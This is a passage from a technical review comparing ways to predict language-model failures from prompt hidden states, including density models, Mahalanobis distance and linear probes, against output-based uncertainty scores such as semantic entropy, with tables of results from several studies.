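For example, suppose two of four answers are right and a user rejects up to two of them. With a perfect score, the user rejects both wrong answers, so accuracy goes from 50% to 67% to 100%, with an average of 72.2%. Rejecting answers in random order gives an average of 50%. If a score leads the user to reject one wrong answer and then one right answer, accuracy goes from 50% to 67% and back to 50%, with an average of 55.6%. That score's rejection ratio is (55.6 − 50)/(72.2 − 50), or about 0.25.

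These are the ratios on four question-answering datasets, with Stable LM first and Mistral second:

| Dataset | Mahalanobis distance | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | −0.03 / −0.04 | 0.28 / 0.33 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | −0.14 / −0.14 | 0.56 / 0.63 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | −0.02 / −0.04 | 0.52 / 0.47 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.29 / 0.38 | 0.35 / 0.47 |
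| Average | 0.02 / 0.04 | 0.43 / 0.48 |

Distance was useful only on mathematics, and even there it did worse than the probability the model assigned to its own answer. Subtracting a background distance didn't help, since the relative version averaged 0.00 and 0.02. On summarisation and translation, plain distance averaged 0.04 with both models.

The benchmark includes a hybrid that combines ranks from distance with a probability-type score. On GSM8K with Stable LM, its 0.50 was the best result of any method. Its averages of 0.42 and 0.47 were almost the same as those for answer probability alone, so distance seems to have helped somewhat on mathematics and very little elsewhere.

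Merging different kinds of input can also make a score look worse. When Vashurin and colleagues pooled the answers from all their tasks and both models and grouped them by length, Mahalanobis distance had a rejection ratio of −0.48 for answers of 7 to 24 characters. None of its averages within a single task type was nearly that low. Presumably some tasks had both larger distances and better answers, so the score rejected the easier tasks first.

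### Selecting good answers

Vazhentsev and colleagues repeated the comparison with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on eleven datasets. Again, the methods that use one vector for the whole answer did no better than random rejection in most cases, with GSM8K the exception. Taking the vector from a different layer did not help.

They then changed two things. First, they measured the distance of each generated token and averaged the distances, instead of averaging the vectors and measuring one distance. The order matters because opposite deviations cancel when vectors are averaged. If one token lies 3 units to the left of the centre and another 3 units to the right, their average vector is at the centre and has a distance of 0, whereas the average of their distances is 3.

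Second, they limited the reference set to tokens from good answers. For five of the datasets, an answer counted as good only if it matched the correct one exactly. For the rest, it needed a score above 0.3 from AlignScore, a model that checks whether two texts agree on the facts.

With both changes, the distance did better than the whole-answer version on every dataset except SamSum, a set of chat conversations to summarise. Vazhentsev and colleagues also tested the token version without selecting good answers, which isolates the effect of selection. Selection helped consistently, and it raised the rejection ratio by 0.2 to 0.3 on MedQUAD (medical questions) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). For comparison, the average advantage of answer probability over Mahalanobis distance in LM-Polygraph was about 0.4.

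This is the clearest evidence outside Clotho that a density model should be fitted only to inputs the model handled successfully, rather than to everything it has processed. Guérin and colleagues had found only a small gain from removing mistakes, but their image classifiers had made few of them.

The threshold for counting an answer as good mattered on MedQUAD, where 0.3 worked clearly better than the alternatives. Vazhentsev and colleagues explain that a low threshold such as 0.1 lets wrong answers into the reference set, while a high one such as 0.8 leaves out some correct answers. The threshold hardly affected results on the other datasets. Clotho's majority rule is a similar choice that a tester could vary in the same way.

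Their final method computes a distance at every layer, compresses these distances with PCA, and trains a linear regression to predict answer quality from the result and the answer's probability. Because it learns from both good and bad answers, it is closer to a probe than to Clotho. The table shows its rejection ratios for Llama.

| Dataset | Answer probability alone | Regression trained on the same dataset | Regression trained on other datasets |
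|---|---|---|---|
| MedQUAD | 0.356 | 0.575 | 0.304 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.277 | 0.353 | 0.122 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.582 | 0.542 | 0.598 |
| MMLU | 0.405 | 0.816 | 0.681 |

On three of these four datasets, the regression did much better when its training examples came from the dataset it scored. On MedQUAD and TruthfulQA, a regression trained on other datasets did worse than the probability it used as an input. Clotho's density also depends on reference inputs from the task being scored, so it may be just as hard to reuse.

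### Questions that have no answer

Du's experiment is the closest to Clotho in timing because it uses only the prompt. Du wrote pairs of prompts in which a small change makes the question unanswerable. For example, "What is the next prime number after 29?" is paired with a question asking for the next prime after the largest prime number. A code question about the largest item in a list is paired with one about an empty list, and "capital of France" becomes "capital of France in 2050".

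For each prompt, Du averaged the last-layer states of all the tokens and subtracted the average over all prompts in the run. The score was the cosine distance between the resulting vector and the centroid (the average vector) of the answerable prompts of the same type. Du tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. The p-values come from a test that shuffles the labels thousands of times and counts how often the shuffled labels produce a gap at least as large.

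| Type of prompt | Pairs | AUROC across the three models | p-values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 50 | 0.78 to 0.84 | below 0.0001 for all three |
| Facts | 10 | 0.66 to 0.71 | 0.36 to 0.57 |
| Code | 30 | 0.77 to 0.82 | 0.008 for Qwen, 0.11 for Llama, 0.16 for Mistral |

The result for mathematics is strong. The code result is odd because its AUROC is nearly as high, but two of its three p-values are not significant. A likely reason is that Du scored the same answerable prompts used to compute the centroid. Each had pulled the centroid slightly towards itself, unlike the unanswerable prompts.

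This effect can be large in a space with thousands of dimensions. Suppose 30 answerable and 30 unanswerable prompts had vectors of equal length, all at right angles to each other, so that the vectors contained no information about answerability. The cosine between each answerable prompt and the average of all 30 answerable prompts would be 1/√30 = 0.18, which gives a distance of 0.82. Every unanswerable prompt would have a distance of 1. The AUROC would therefore be 1, but a new answerable prompt at right angles to the rest would also have a distance of 1, the same as the unanswerable prompts.

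Subtracting the average of all 60 prompts, as Du did, changes the two distances to 0.87 and 1.13. For Mistral on code, Du measured averages of 0.88 and 1.17. Real prompt vectors are not all at right angles to each other, so the match could be partly a coincidence, but the calculation shows that a gap of this size can arise without any real difference between the groups.

Du's shuffling test accounts for this problem by computing a new centroid after each shuffle, so its p-values are more trustworthy than the AUROCs. The p-values show a real difference for mathematics, but the AUROC on new mathematics prompts would probably be somewhat lower than 0.78 to 0.84. Leaving each answerable prompt out of the centroid used to score it would give a fairer estimate.

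For facts, Du argues that sample size alone doesn't explain the lack of a signal, since an earlier test on mathematics reached significance with samples that small. That rules out an effect as large as the one for mathematics, but ten pairs could easily miss a smaller one. Du's explanation is that "capital of France in 2050" reads like any other factual question, whereas an undefined quantity disrupts the normal form of an arithmetic problem.

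The wording of the prompts could also explain part of the mathematics result. Many of the unanswerable versions replace a number with a phrase such as "the largest prime number" or "the last Fibonacci number", so they contain fewer digits and look less like ordinary arithmetic. In all three models, 19 of the 50 unanswerable mathematics prompts were closer to the centroid for factual questions than to the one for mathematics. Du acknowledges that unusual wording, rather than answerability, could produce the distances. A comparison with a simple text classifier would help settle this.

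### Unanswerable is not the same as failed

An unanswerable question doesn't always lead to a failure, because the model can correctly point out the problem. Du read the responses to 20 of the unanswerable mathematics prompts. Llama refused five, partly answered five and made up answers to ten. Qwen refused seven, partly answered three and made up answers to ten. If refusals counted as correct, a quarter to a third of these prompts would be passing inputs.

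Distance did not determine which prompts a model would fail on. Two of the most distant prompts for both models asked for the next prime after the largest prime and for the value of π for a square. Qwen correctly said that these were undefined, while Llama made up answers. Flagging distant prompts would therefore have correctly warned a tester about Llama but raised two false alarms for Qwen. Clotho avoids this problem by labelling inputs according to what the particular model did.

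The answerable side has a similar gap. Du treated a prompt as answerable if it had a well-defined answer, whether or not the model got it right, so the centroid could include arithmetic problems that the model fails. Some other labels are debatable. "What is 17 multiplied by the current number of moons of Jupiter?" counts as unanswerable, although astronomers publish a count and a model could give a reasonable answer that states the date of the count.

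Du also compared the score with signals measured after generation. Sampling five answers and measuring their disagreement gave an AUROC of only 0.30 to 0.62 for mathematics, often because the model gave the same wrong answer every time. Searching a single answer for words such as "undefined" or "cannot" gave 0.63 to 0.73. Neither method uses a centroid, so neither benefits from the bias described above, which makes the comparison somewhat too favourable to distance. The results do show that disagreement can miss failures in which a model is consistently wrong about a question that makes no sense.

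### Early layers or late layers?

Du reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Yoon and colleagues about which layer the vector should come from. Du measured the gap between the average distances of unanswerable and answerable prompts at every layer, using 20 mathematics pairs. The gap peaked at about 1, at layer 2 in Llama, layer 4 in Mistral and layer 5 in Qwen, and fell to less than half of that by the last layer. Yoon and colleagues found that their method, Clotho, did much worse with vectors from one-third of the way up the model than with vectors from two-thirds.

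Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of tokens. Du averaged over the whole prompt, so even an early layer's vector reflects which words are present. Clotho uses only the last token, and after two layers, attention has had only two steps in which to bring it information from the rest of the prompt.

The two methods also predict different things. A phrase like "the largest prime number" is unusual in an arithmetic question regardless of how the model processes it, and early layers may be enough to detect that. Whether a model will correctly add up a particular list of odd numbers depends on how well it processes the list, and this could be detectable only many layers later.

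Du's layer comparison also uses a different measure, the gap between two averages rather than an AUROC. A gap of 1 with widely scattered distances can separate two groups less well than a gap of 0.5 with tightly packed ones, so the layer with the largest gap isn't necessarily the best for prediction. Du calls for a systematic comparison of early layers, last layers and last-token vectors across tasks. Running it on prompts labeled with the model's actual successes and failures would also show whether Du's early signal is related to the errors that Clotho predicts.

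## Would a classifier trained on failures as well do better?

Unlike Clotho's density model, a probe learns from failing inputs as well as passing ones. In studies from 2025 and 2026, probes that predicted failures before generation reached AUROCs as high as 0.91, compared with Clotho's average of 0.716. But these results come from different tasks and models, so they don't show which method is better.

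### How a linear probe works

A linear probe multiplies each coordinate of the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results. The usual version, logistic regression, converts the sum to a probability:

P(fail|h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Here h is the hidden state at the last prompt token, w is the list of weights, w·h is the weighted sum, and b is a constant. Each training prompt is labeled 1 if it fails and 0 if it passes, and training adjusts w and b to make the observed labels as probable as possible. To predict a success rate instead, researchers can fit an ordinary linear regression to the share of correct answers.

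In the earlier one-number example, passing inputs centre on 0 and failing ones on 1. If the two groups are equally large, the probe's best weight is 1 and its best constant is −½. With these values, the probe ranks inputs as well as any score can, with an AUROC of 0.76 compared with 0.64 for surprise.

Probes have thousands of weights and are often trained on only a few hundred labels. With 500 prompts and 4,096 coordinates, some set of weights will almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore penalise large weights and measure AUROC on prompts left out of training.

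Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, use a simpler probe with no weights to optimise. They average the hidden states of the questions a model answered correctly, do the same for the ones it got wrong, and score new questions along the line between the two averages:

w = μ(pass) − μ(fail)

score(h) = (h − m)·w / ‖w‖

The point m is halfway between the averages, and a higher score means that success is more likely. Suppose the passing average is (3, 1) and the failing average is (1, 1), with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. A question at (2.5, 7) scores 0.5, slightly on the passing side. The second coordinate doesn't affect the score because the averages don't differ there. A density model of the passing questions would give this question an extremely low density, since it lies six standard deviations from the passing average.

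### What failure labels add and cost

A logistic probe uses the labels to estimate the ratio of failing to passing density, without modelling either density.

A linear probe predicts failures well only if the risk rises steadily in one direction. If failing inputs have the same centre as passing ones but twice the spread, failures lie on both sides of that centre, and the linear probe's AUROC is 0.5, compared with 0.70 for the density model's surprise score. A small neural network could match the density model here, but it would have to learn a more complicated rule from the same labels.

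A tester who has run and graded a set of inputs already has the failure labels, but their usefulness depends on how often the model fails. For odd numbers with Mistral 7B, about 460 of 500 labeled inputs would be failures, and a density model would use none of them. If a model failed on only 2% of inputs, 500 labels would include about ten failures, which is very little for a probe to learn from. A density model would still have about 490 passing examples.

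A density model might also be better at detecting kinds of failure missing from the training labels. Suppose that in the one-number example a new kind of failure appears at −3. The trained probe gives inputs there a 3% chance of failure, because inputs on the left were safe in training. The density model gives inputs at −3 a surprise score of 5.42, the same as for inputs at 3.

This advantage is a hypothesis, because none of the probe studies discussed here held back one kind of failure during training and then compared the probe with a density model. A density model would help only if the new failures looked unusual, since any that appeared at 0 would get the lowest possible surprise score.

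### Probes on mathematics

Lugoloobi and colleagues trained logistic probes to predict whether models would solve mathematics problems. They chose the layer, token position and penalty size on validation data, then tested the chosen probe once. They also trained two classifiers without access to the hidden states. One used only the number of words in the problem, and the other used TF-IDF, word counts that give more weight to words found in few problems.

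The table shows AUROCs averaged over three test sets: GSM8K, MATH (competition-style problems) and AIME 2025 (a hard contest for school students). "Majority" is a majority vote over five answers.

| Model | Success rule | Linear probe | TF-IDF | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Greedy | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Majority | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Greedy | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
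| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Majority | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Greedy | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Majority | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

In five of the six rows, the probe beats both text baselines by at least 0.08. In the remaining row, for Qwen2.5-1.5B with greedy decoding, counting words works better than the linear probe. A small neural network trained on the same hidden states reached 0.75. For the same model, the probe's AUROC rises from 0.68 to 0.85 when the success rule changes. Part of that increase may be noise, because AIME 2025 has only 30 problems and presumably accounts for a third of each average.

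Another possibility is that the probe recognises problems that anyone would find hard. Lugoloobi and colleagues examined this using about 4,000 contest problems with difficulty ratings based on students' results. They trained on 640, validated on 160 and tested on 2,975. For both Qwen2.5-Math models, the probe's predictions had a Spearman correlation of 0.64 with the models' success rates, compared with 0.47 for TF-IDF and 0.27 for length.

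The same hidden states predicted the human ratings better, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.87. But for another model, GPT-OSS-20B, the probe trained on the model's own results predicted its failures better than the human ratings did. So the probe had learned something about what was hard for that model in particular. The probe's accuracy dropped when the model reasoned for longer.

### Probes on code

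Lugoloobi and colleagues also used LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems with automatic tests. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of five programs passed. The linear probe had an AUROC of 0.91 for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and 0.90 for the 7B version, the highest among the models they tested. Length alone never exceeded 0.64, but TF-IDF reached 0.86, so much of what makes a programming problem hard for these models can be predicted from its vocabulary.

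In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Carlo Di Cicco tested whether such a probe merely detects prompt length. He used 444 LiveCodeBench tasks and one model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which solved 40% of them on its first attempt. For each of 50 random splits, he trained the probe on 80% of the tasks (about 355) and tested it on the rest. He chose the layer and the penalty using only the training tasks.

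Di Cicco then removed the linear effect of length from every coordinate of the hidden state. For example, if a coordinate averages 2 + 0.01 × the number of tokens, its expected value for a 300-token prompt is 5. If the actual value is 6, the probe receives only the difference, 1.

| Information given to the classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Hidden state | 0.881 |
| Hidden state with length removed | 0.842 |
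| Prompt length alone | 0.657 |

Length explains little of the probe's performance. Subtracting a straight-line effect of length could leave a curved one, but three nonlinear models using length alone did no better than 0.657. The probe's reported margin of error, ±0.008, reflects variation between splits of the same 444 tasks, so the uncertainty for new tasks is larger.

Di Cicco does not control for task difficulty. LiveCodeBench labels its tasks easy, medium or hard, but the paper does not report how well those labels alone predict success. They could predict it very well. Suppose the model solved 80% of easy tasks, 30% of medium ones and 10% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each. It would then solve 40% overall, as it did here, and ranking tasks by difficulty label alone would have an AUROC of 0.82.

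A probe that detects difficulty would still be useful when tasks have no difficulty labels, but it might not show which of two hard tasks the model will solve. Testing the probe within each difficulty level, or comparing it with a baseline that includes the level and the topic, would show how much information the hidden state adds.

### From trivia to other questions

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested whether a probe works on questions unlike its training examples. They used six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and generated one answer per question with greedy decoding. For each model, they trained the difference-of-averages probe on TriviaQA, then applied it unchanged to five other question sets.

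The paper compares the density model with two alternatives. The first is a text classifier trained on question embeddings from a separate OpenAI model and labels showing which questions the tested model had answered correctly. The second is asking the tested model for a confidence score from 0 to 100. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the six models.

| Test questions | Probe | Text classifier | Stated confidence |
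|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (held-out questions) | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The probe transferred well to cities and birth years, which is evidence that it uses more than the topics of the trivia questions. It also transferred to simple arithmetic such as "What is 5 plus 2?". On GSM8K, where a model has to work out which calculations to do, it was barely better than guessing.

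The hidden states may contain information about mathematics despite the poor transfer. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also trained probes on each question set separately and got decent results on all of them. The directions from the smaller sets were mostly at right angles to one another, so each probably picked up cues specific to its own questions. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes on mathematics problems, and these did much better on mathematics than the trivia probe, though with different models.

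The TriviaQA row is the most relevant to someone who works on one fixed task, as Clotho's users do, because its training and test questions come from the same source. On TriviaQA, the text classifier beat the probe for five of the six models. The classifier needed no hidden states from the model being tested, so a tester with many labels might do just as well by embedding the prompts with a separate model.

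The probe did as well with 2,560 labeled questions as with the full 48,540, and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues describe its performance as robust with 160. Clotho uses 500 labels, which is more than 160 but fewer than 2,560.

### Wrong answers and refusals

Some models replied "I don't know" to some questions, and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues counted these replies as wrong. These questions had the lowest probe scores, below those the models tried to answer and got wrong. Part of the AUROC may therefore come from predicting refusals, which a user would notice anyway. Confabulations, or confident wrong answers, are more dangerous.

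Vladimir Kazei separated the two in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*. He wrote ConfabQA, a set of 784 factual questions in three categories: well-known facts, obscure facts, and facts from after the models' training data ended. Qwen3-1.7B correctly answered 62% of the questions in the first category, 33% in the second and 20% in the third. Predicting success on every question about a well-known fact and failure on all the others would be right 74% of the time, without using hidden states.

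Kazei therefore compared each probe with the strongest of four baselines built from the question text and its annotations. The baseline with the most information included the domain and the expected-difficulty category. The table shows each probe's accuracy gain over its strongest baseline, in percentage points. PopQA is another set of factual questions.

| Model | Questions | What the probe predicts | Gain |
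|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | ConfabQA | Correct or not | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | ConfabQA | Refusal or wrong answer | 7.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | ConfabQA | Refusal or wrong answer | 16.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | ConfabQA | Refusal or wrong answer | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | PopQA | Correct or not | 4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | PopQA | Correct or not | 24.9 |

On ConfabQA, Qwen's hidden states added little to how well correctness could be predicted from the question alone. They were more useful for predicting refusals, probably because refusing is something the model is about to do. Most of Qwen's refusals began with "As of my knowledge cutoff", and the probe's direction corresponded closely to the token "As". Llama's hidden states added much more on PopQA, and about 83% of their correctness signal remained when Kazei left refusals out of the evaluation. Results for one model may therefore not hold for another.

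Kazei reports the best of 29 layers for the Qwen probe but the best of only four baselines, so a gain of a point or two can arise by chance.

Kazei also looked for a feature that marked Qwen's confabulations and found none. He interprets this to mean that the model attempts an answer by default and confabulates when the fact is missing. He did not test a density model, but if he is right, one would have the same difficulty as a probe, because the hidden states for wrong answers would lie among those for right ones.

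### Predicting failure without a probe on hidden states

*From Input Perception to Predictive Insight* (Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi, 2025) used the probabilities a model assigns to the tokens of the prompt. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability given the tokens before it. In base 2, a token with probability ½ has a surprisal of 1, and one with probability 1/16 has a surprisal of 4.

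Prompt likelihood, which did badly in Clotho's evaluation, averages the surprisals of the tokens, so it can hide a problem in just a few of them. Four tokens with surprisals of 4, 4, 4 and 4 have the same average as four with 1, 1, 1 and 13, but only the second set contains a token that the model gave a very low probability. Mi and colleagues therefore used the maximum as well as the average, along with measures such as the model's uncertainty about the next token.

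The tasks required models to recognise idioms, metaphors and metonymy (for example, "Washington" for the US government). One version computed the measures around the difficult phrase, using the location given in the datasets. The method uses no hidden states, but it needs failure labels to train the classifier that combines the measures into a prediction.

Mi and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct (precision) with the share of failures caught (recall):

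F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With Llama 3.1 8B on idioms, a small neural network scored 0 out of 100 using average log probability, 41 using the sentence-level measures and 50 using the measures around the idiom. Focusing on the difficult phrase generally helped most with larger models.

F1 depends heavily on how often the model fails and where the alarm threshold is set. For Llama 3.2 1B on one metonymy dataset, all three baselines and the sentence-level method scored exactly 98.9. Flagging every input would produce that score if 97.8% of the model's answers were wrong, so the classifiers had probably learned to flag everything. F1 is 0 whenever no failing input crosses the threshold, even if failing inputs score higher than passing ones. Mi and colleagues report no AUROC, so it is hard to tell how well their measures rank inputs.

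Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, need no failure labels. They add an instruction asking the model whether it can answer the question accurately, and compare its scores z for the next tokens "Yes" and "No" without generating either:

P(Yes) = exp(z(Yes)) / [exp(z(Yes)) + exp(z(No))]

They compute this value at many layers and token positions and take a weighted average centred on the last layer and last token. With their default setting, the last layer gets about 72% of the layer weight and the one before it 27%. The weights across token positions follow a similar pattern. Even this small amount of averaging raised the mean AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B from 0.555 to 0.642 over TriviaQA, SciQ and GSM8K. Qwen2.5 14B had the highest mean, 0.671.

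On TriviaQA with Llama 3.1 8B, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' trained probe had an AUROC of 0.804, compared with 0.687 for the untrained score. On GSM8K, the same trivia probe had an AUROC of 0.534, compared with 0.657 for the untrained score. The comparison is rough because Chen and colleagues used different prompts and grading rules, but it suggests that failure labels help most when they come from the task being scored. Without labels from that task, asking the model may be safer than reusing a probe from another task.

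### A density model trained on both groups

A density model can also learn from failures. *Hallucination as an Anomaly* (Nielsen, Cunegatti and colleagues, 2026) presents PCNet, a detector built around a probabilistic circuit, which is a network that combines simple distributions by adding and multiplying them. A Gaussian mixture is a basic example with a single layer of addition. PCNet uses a small neural network to reduce the hidden state to 128 numbers, then scores how surprising the result is.

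Training uses pairs of hidden states, one from factual text and one from a hallucination. With z⁺ for the shortened factual state, z⁻ for the shortened hallucinated state, and log C for the circuit's log density, the quantity to minimise is the average over pairs of

a × [−log C(z⁺)] + (1 − a) × max(0, g + log C(z⁻) − log C(z⁺))

The left-hand term fits the density in the ordinary way, making factual states likely. The right-hand term adds a penalty unless the hallucinated state's log density is at least g lower than the factual state's. The number a sets the balance between the two terms. Suppose g is 2 and the factual state has a log density of −3. If the hallucinated state has a log density of −4, the penalty is 2 − 4 + 3 = 1. If training lowers that log density to −6, the penalty is 0.

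PCNet is therefore a hybrid of a density model and a classifier. Failures directly shape both its density and the network that shortens the vectors, but they influence Clotho only indirectly. Nielsen and colleagues describe the circuit's score as unnormalised, so it isn't a true probability density, and raising it for factual states doesn't automatically lower it elsewhere. Much of the separation may come from the penalty.

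PCNet's average AUROC over four datasets was between 0.88 and 0.92 for each of four models. On TruthfulQA, the hardest dataset, it ranged from 0.66 to 0.81. On CoQA, 100 training examples were almost enough for the best result. These results provide little evidence about predictions from the prompt alone, because PCNet monitors the hidden state at every step of generation.

PCNet also beat a linear probe, whose averages were between 0.46 and 0.62. But that probe was trained to predict how much a model's sampled answers vary in meaning, not whether they are correct. Nielsen and colleagues did not compare PCNet with a probe trained on the same factual and hallucinated examples.

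### The missing comparison

We found no experiment that tests a density model and a probe with the same prompts, correctness labels and language model. *ALIEN* (2025) includes linear probes and Mahalanobis distance among its baselines, but its task is text classification, where the model chooses from a fixed list of labels. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) fits Mahalanobis scores to each task's own training data, but measures them on generated tokens.

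Comparing AUROCs from separate studies can't establish whether a classifier trained on failures as well would do better. Di Cicco's probe had an AUROC of 0.881 on programming problems, 0.165 above Clotho's average. But Clotho's results ranged from 0.571 to 0.905 depending on the task and the model, so the choice of problems could explain the whole difference.

Clotho's eight tasks would suit the experiment. Yoon and colleagues have already labelled the inputs with all three models, so the models would not need to generate new answers. Training the probes would also be quick. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained theirs on 10,000 stored vectors in under three minutes on an ordinary processor.

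For each task and model, every method should receive the same 500 labelled inputs and hidden states from the same layer, then score the same remaining inputs. The comparison could include:

- Clotho's mixture, fitted to the passing inputs
- two mixtures, one for passing inputs and one for failing ones, with their density ratio as the score
- a logistic probe and a difference-of-averages probe
- classifiers that use only length, wording or the source of the input

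Researchers should repeat the test with inputs chosen at random for labelling, because Clotho's selection rules favour inputs that help a density model. They should also vary the number of labelled inputs and the share of failures among them. A linear probe might do best on tasks whose inputs form a single cloud, such as spelling, and a mixture model on tasks whose inputs form several clusters, such as JSON repair.

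The researchers could also test the hypothesis about unfamiliar failures on JSON repair by removing all failures caused by missing brackets from the training labels and keeping the other failures. They could then measure how highly each method ranks missing-bracket failures among new inputs. If density ranked them higher than the probe did, that would be a reason to use density even on tasks where the probe has the better overall AUROC.

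## Is it worth deciding before generation instead of reading the output?

Predicting failure from the prompt saves the most work when there are many inputs and the model doesn't have to answer them all, as when a tester has 20,000 possible test inputs. It saves less for a service that replies to every customer, because the service generates the outputs anyway and can examine them. In Clotho's evaluation, the best output-based score ranked inputs better than Clotho on average, but Clotho did much better on syntax bugs, where every output-based score was weak.

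### Scores computed from the output

Yoon and colleagues compared Clotho with four post-generation scores:

- Token probability is the average log probability that the model gave to the tokens of one output.
- Token entropy measures how evenly the model spread its probability over the possible next tokens, averaged over one output.
- Semantic entropy measures how much ten sampled outputs differ in meaning.
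- Output-state variance takes the hidden state at the last token of each of the ten outputs and adds up the variance of every coordinate.

To compute semantic entropy, a second language model first groups the outputs that mean the same thing. If a share s of the outputs falls in each group, then

semantic entropy = −Σ s log s

If seven of ten answers agree, two others agree with each other, and one matches none of the others, the entropy is 0.80. If all ten agree, the entropy is 0, whether their shared answer is right or wrong.

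### How Clotho compared

The table gives each score's rank correlation with the pass rates, averaged over the eight tasks. A higher value means a better ranking.

| Score | Outputs per new input | Gemma | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output-state variance | 10 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Clotho | 0 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Semantic entropy | 10 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Token entropy | 1 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
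| Token probability | 1 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

Output-state variance was the best score on six of eight tasks with Llama and five with Mistral, but only two with Gemma. Clotho was best in six of the 24 combinations of task and model. Yoon and colleagues describe Clotho as comparable to the post-generation scores. This is fair for semantic entropy, but it overstates how well Clotho did against output-state variance, at least with Llama.

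Over all tasks and models, Clotho's average correlation is 0.37, lower than the 0.45 of output-state variance. The gap would be larger without syntax bugs, with averages of 0.36 and 0.52. On that task, Clotho's correlations were 0.696, 0.328 and 0.391 for Gemma, Llama and Mistral, while those of output-state variance were −0.069, 0.161 and −0.168.

The scores based on ten outputs have a built-in advantage when a question has only one correct answer, because any disagreement among the ten answers means at least one is wrong. If the pass rate is also computed from those ten runs, chance variation in the runs affects both the score and the pass rate, which raises their correlation further. But the advantage disappears when the model gives the same wrong answer every time. All three models fail most of the syntax-bug inputs, so perhaps they often give the same wrong line, although Yoon and colleagues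 do not report how often this happened.

### Errors the model repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how well detectors find self-consistent errors, where 15 sampled answers all mean the same as the model's wrong greedy answer. The table shows the range of AUROCs across four models and two question sets. The probe here uses hidden states from the finished answer.

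| Detector | Repeated errors | Varying errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

Part of semantic entropy's drop is true by definition, since repeated errors are defined by agreement and semantic entropy measures agreement. In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) addressed this by sorting errors by agreement, then scoring them with two other measures, word overlap and similarity in meaning between whole responses. Repeated errors were still harder to detect, with AUROC 0.08 to 0.29 lower. Errors where at least two of three samples gave the same wrong answer made up 59% to 77% of all errors in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

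Detectors based on disagreement may miss a growing share of errors as models improve. On science questions, Tan and colleagues found that larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more.

Other researchers have found the same weakness in different settings. Du's unanswerable mathematics questions often produced the same wrong answer on every attempt. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) found that perplexity, entropy and self-checking scores were better at separating consistent answers from inconsistent ones than right answers from wrong ones. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), the entropy of failing programs overlapped heavily with that of correct ones. Combining token-level and meaning-level scores helps with some failures, but consistently confident errors remain hard to identify, according to *From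 Tokens to Semantics* (2026).

A density score does not depend on disagreement, so it could in principle catch a repeated error. The closest evidence is an overlap analysis of Llama on four tasks. Yoon and colleagues took the inputs that failed in at least eight of ten runs and checked which ranked in the top quarter of all inputs by Clotho's score, output-state variance or token entropy. All three scores flagged the same input in only 5.7% to 15% of cases. Clotho alone flagged 22.3% of the frequently failing odd-number inputs, the largest share that any score flagged alone.

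Between them, the three scores flagged 55.7% of these inputs on syntax bugs, and more on the other tasks. The syntax-bug figure is slightly below the 58% (1 − 0.75³) that three independent random selections of a quarter each would include on average. Yoon and colleagues suggest combining Clotho with output-based scores, which seems reasonable given the small overlap, but they did not test a combined score.

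### What a prediction costs

Yoon and colleagues extracted the prompt states for a whole test suite in a few minutes, while generating all the outputs took several days. Fitting the mixture to 500 labelled inputs took 4.4 seconds on average and always less than 14 seconds.

The labelling runs take more compute. Clotho generates about 4,900 outputs per task to build its reference set, no matter how many inputs it later scores. The table compares this with methods that need one or ten outputs for every input.

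| Inputs to rank | Clotho | One output each | Ten outputs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4,900 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 4,900 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 100,000 | 4,900 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |

For 1,000 inputs, measuring token entropy takes one generated answer per input, about a fifth of the 4,900 answers Clotho needs. Token entropy also needs no correctness labels, whereas a person or program has to check Clotho's answers. Clotho compares better as the number of inputs grows, as long as the task and instruction stay the same.

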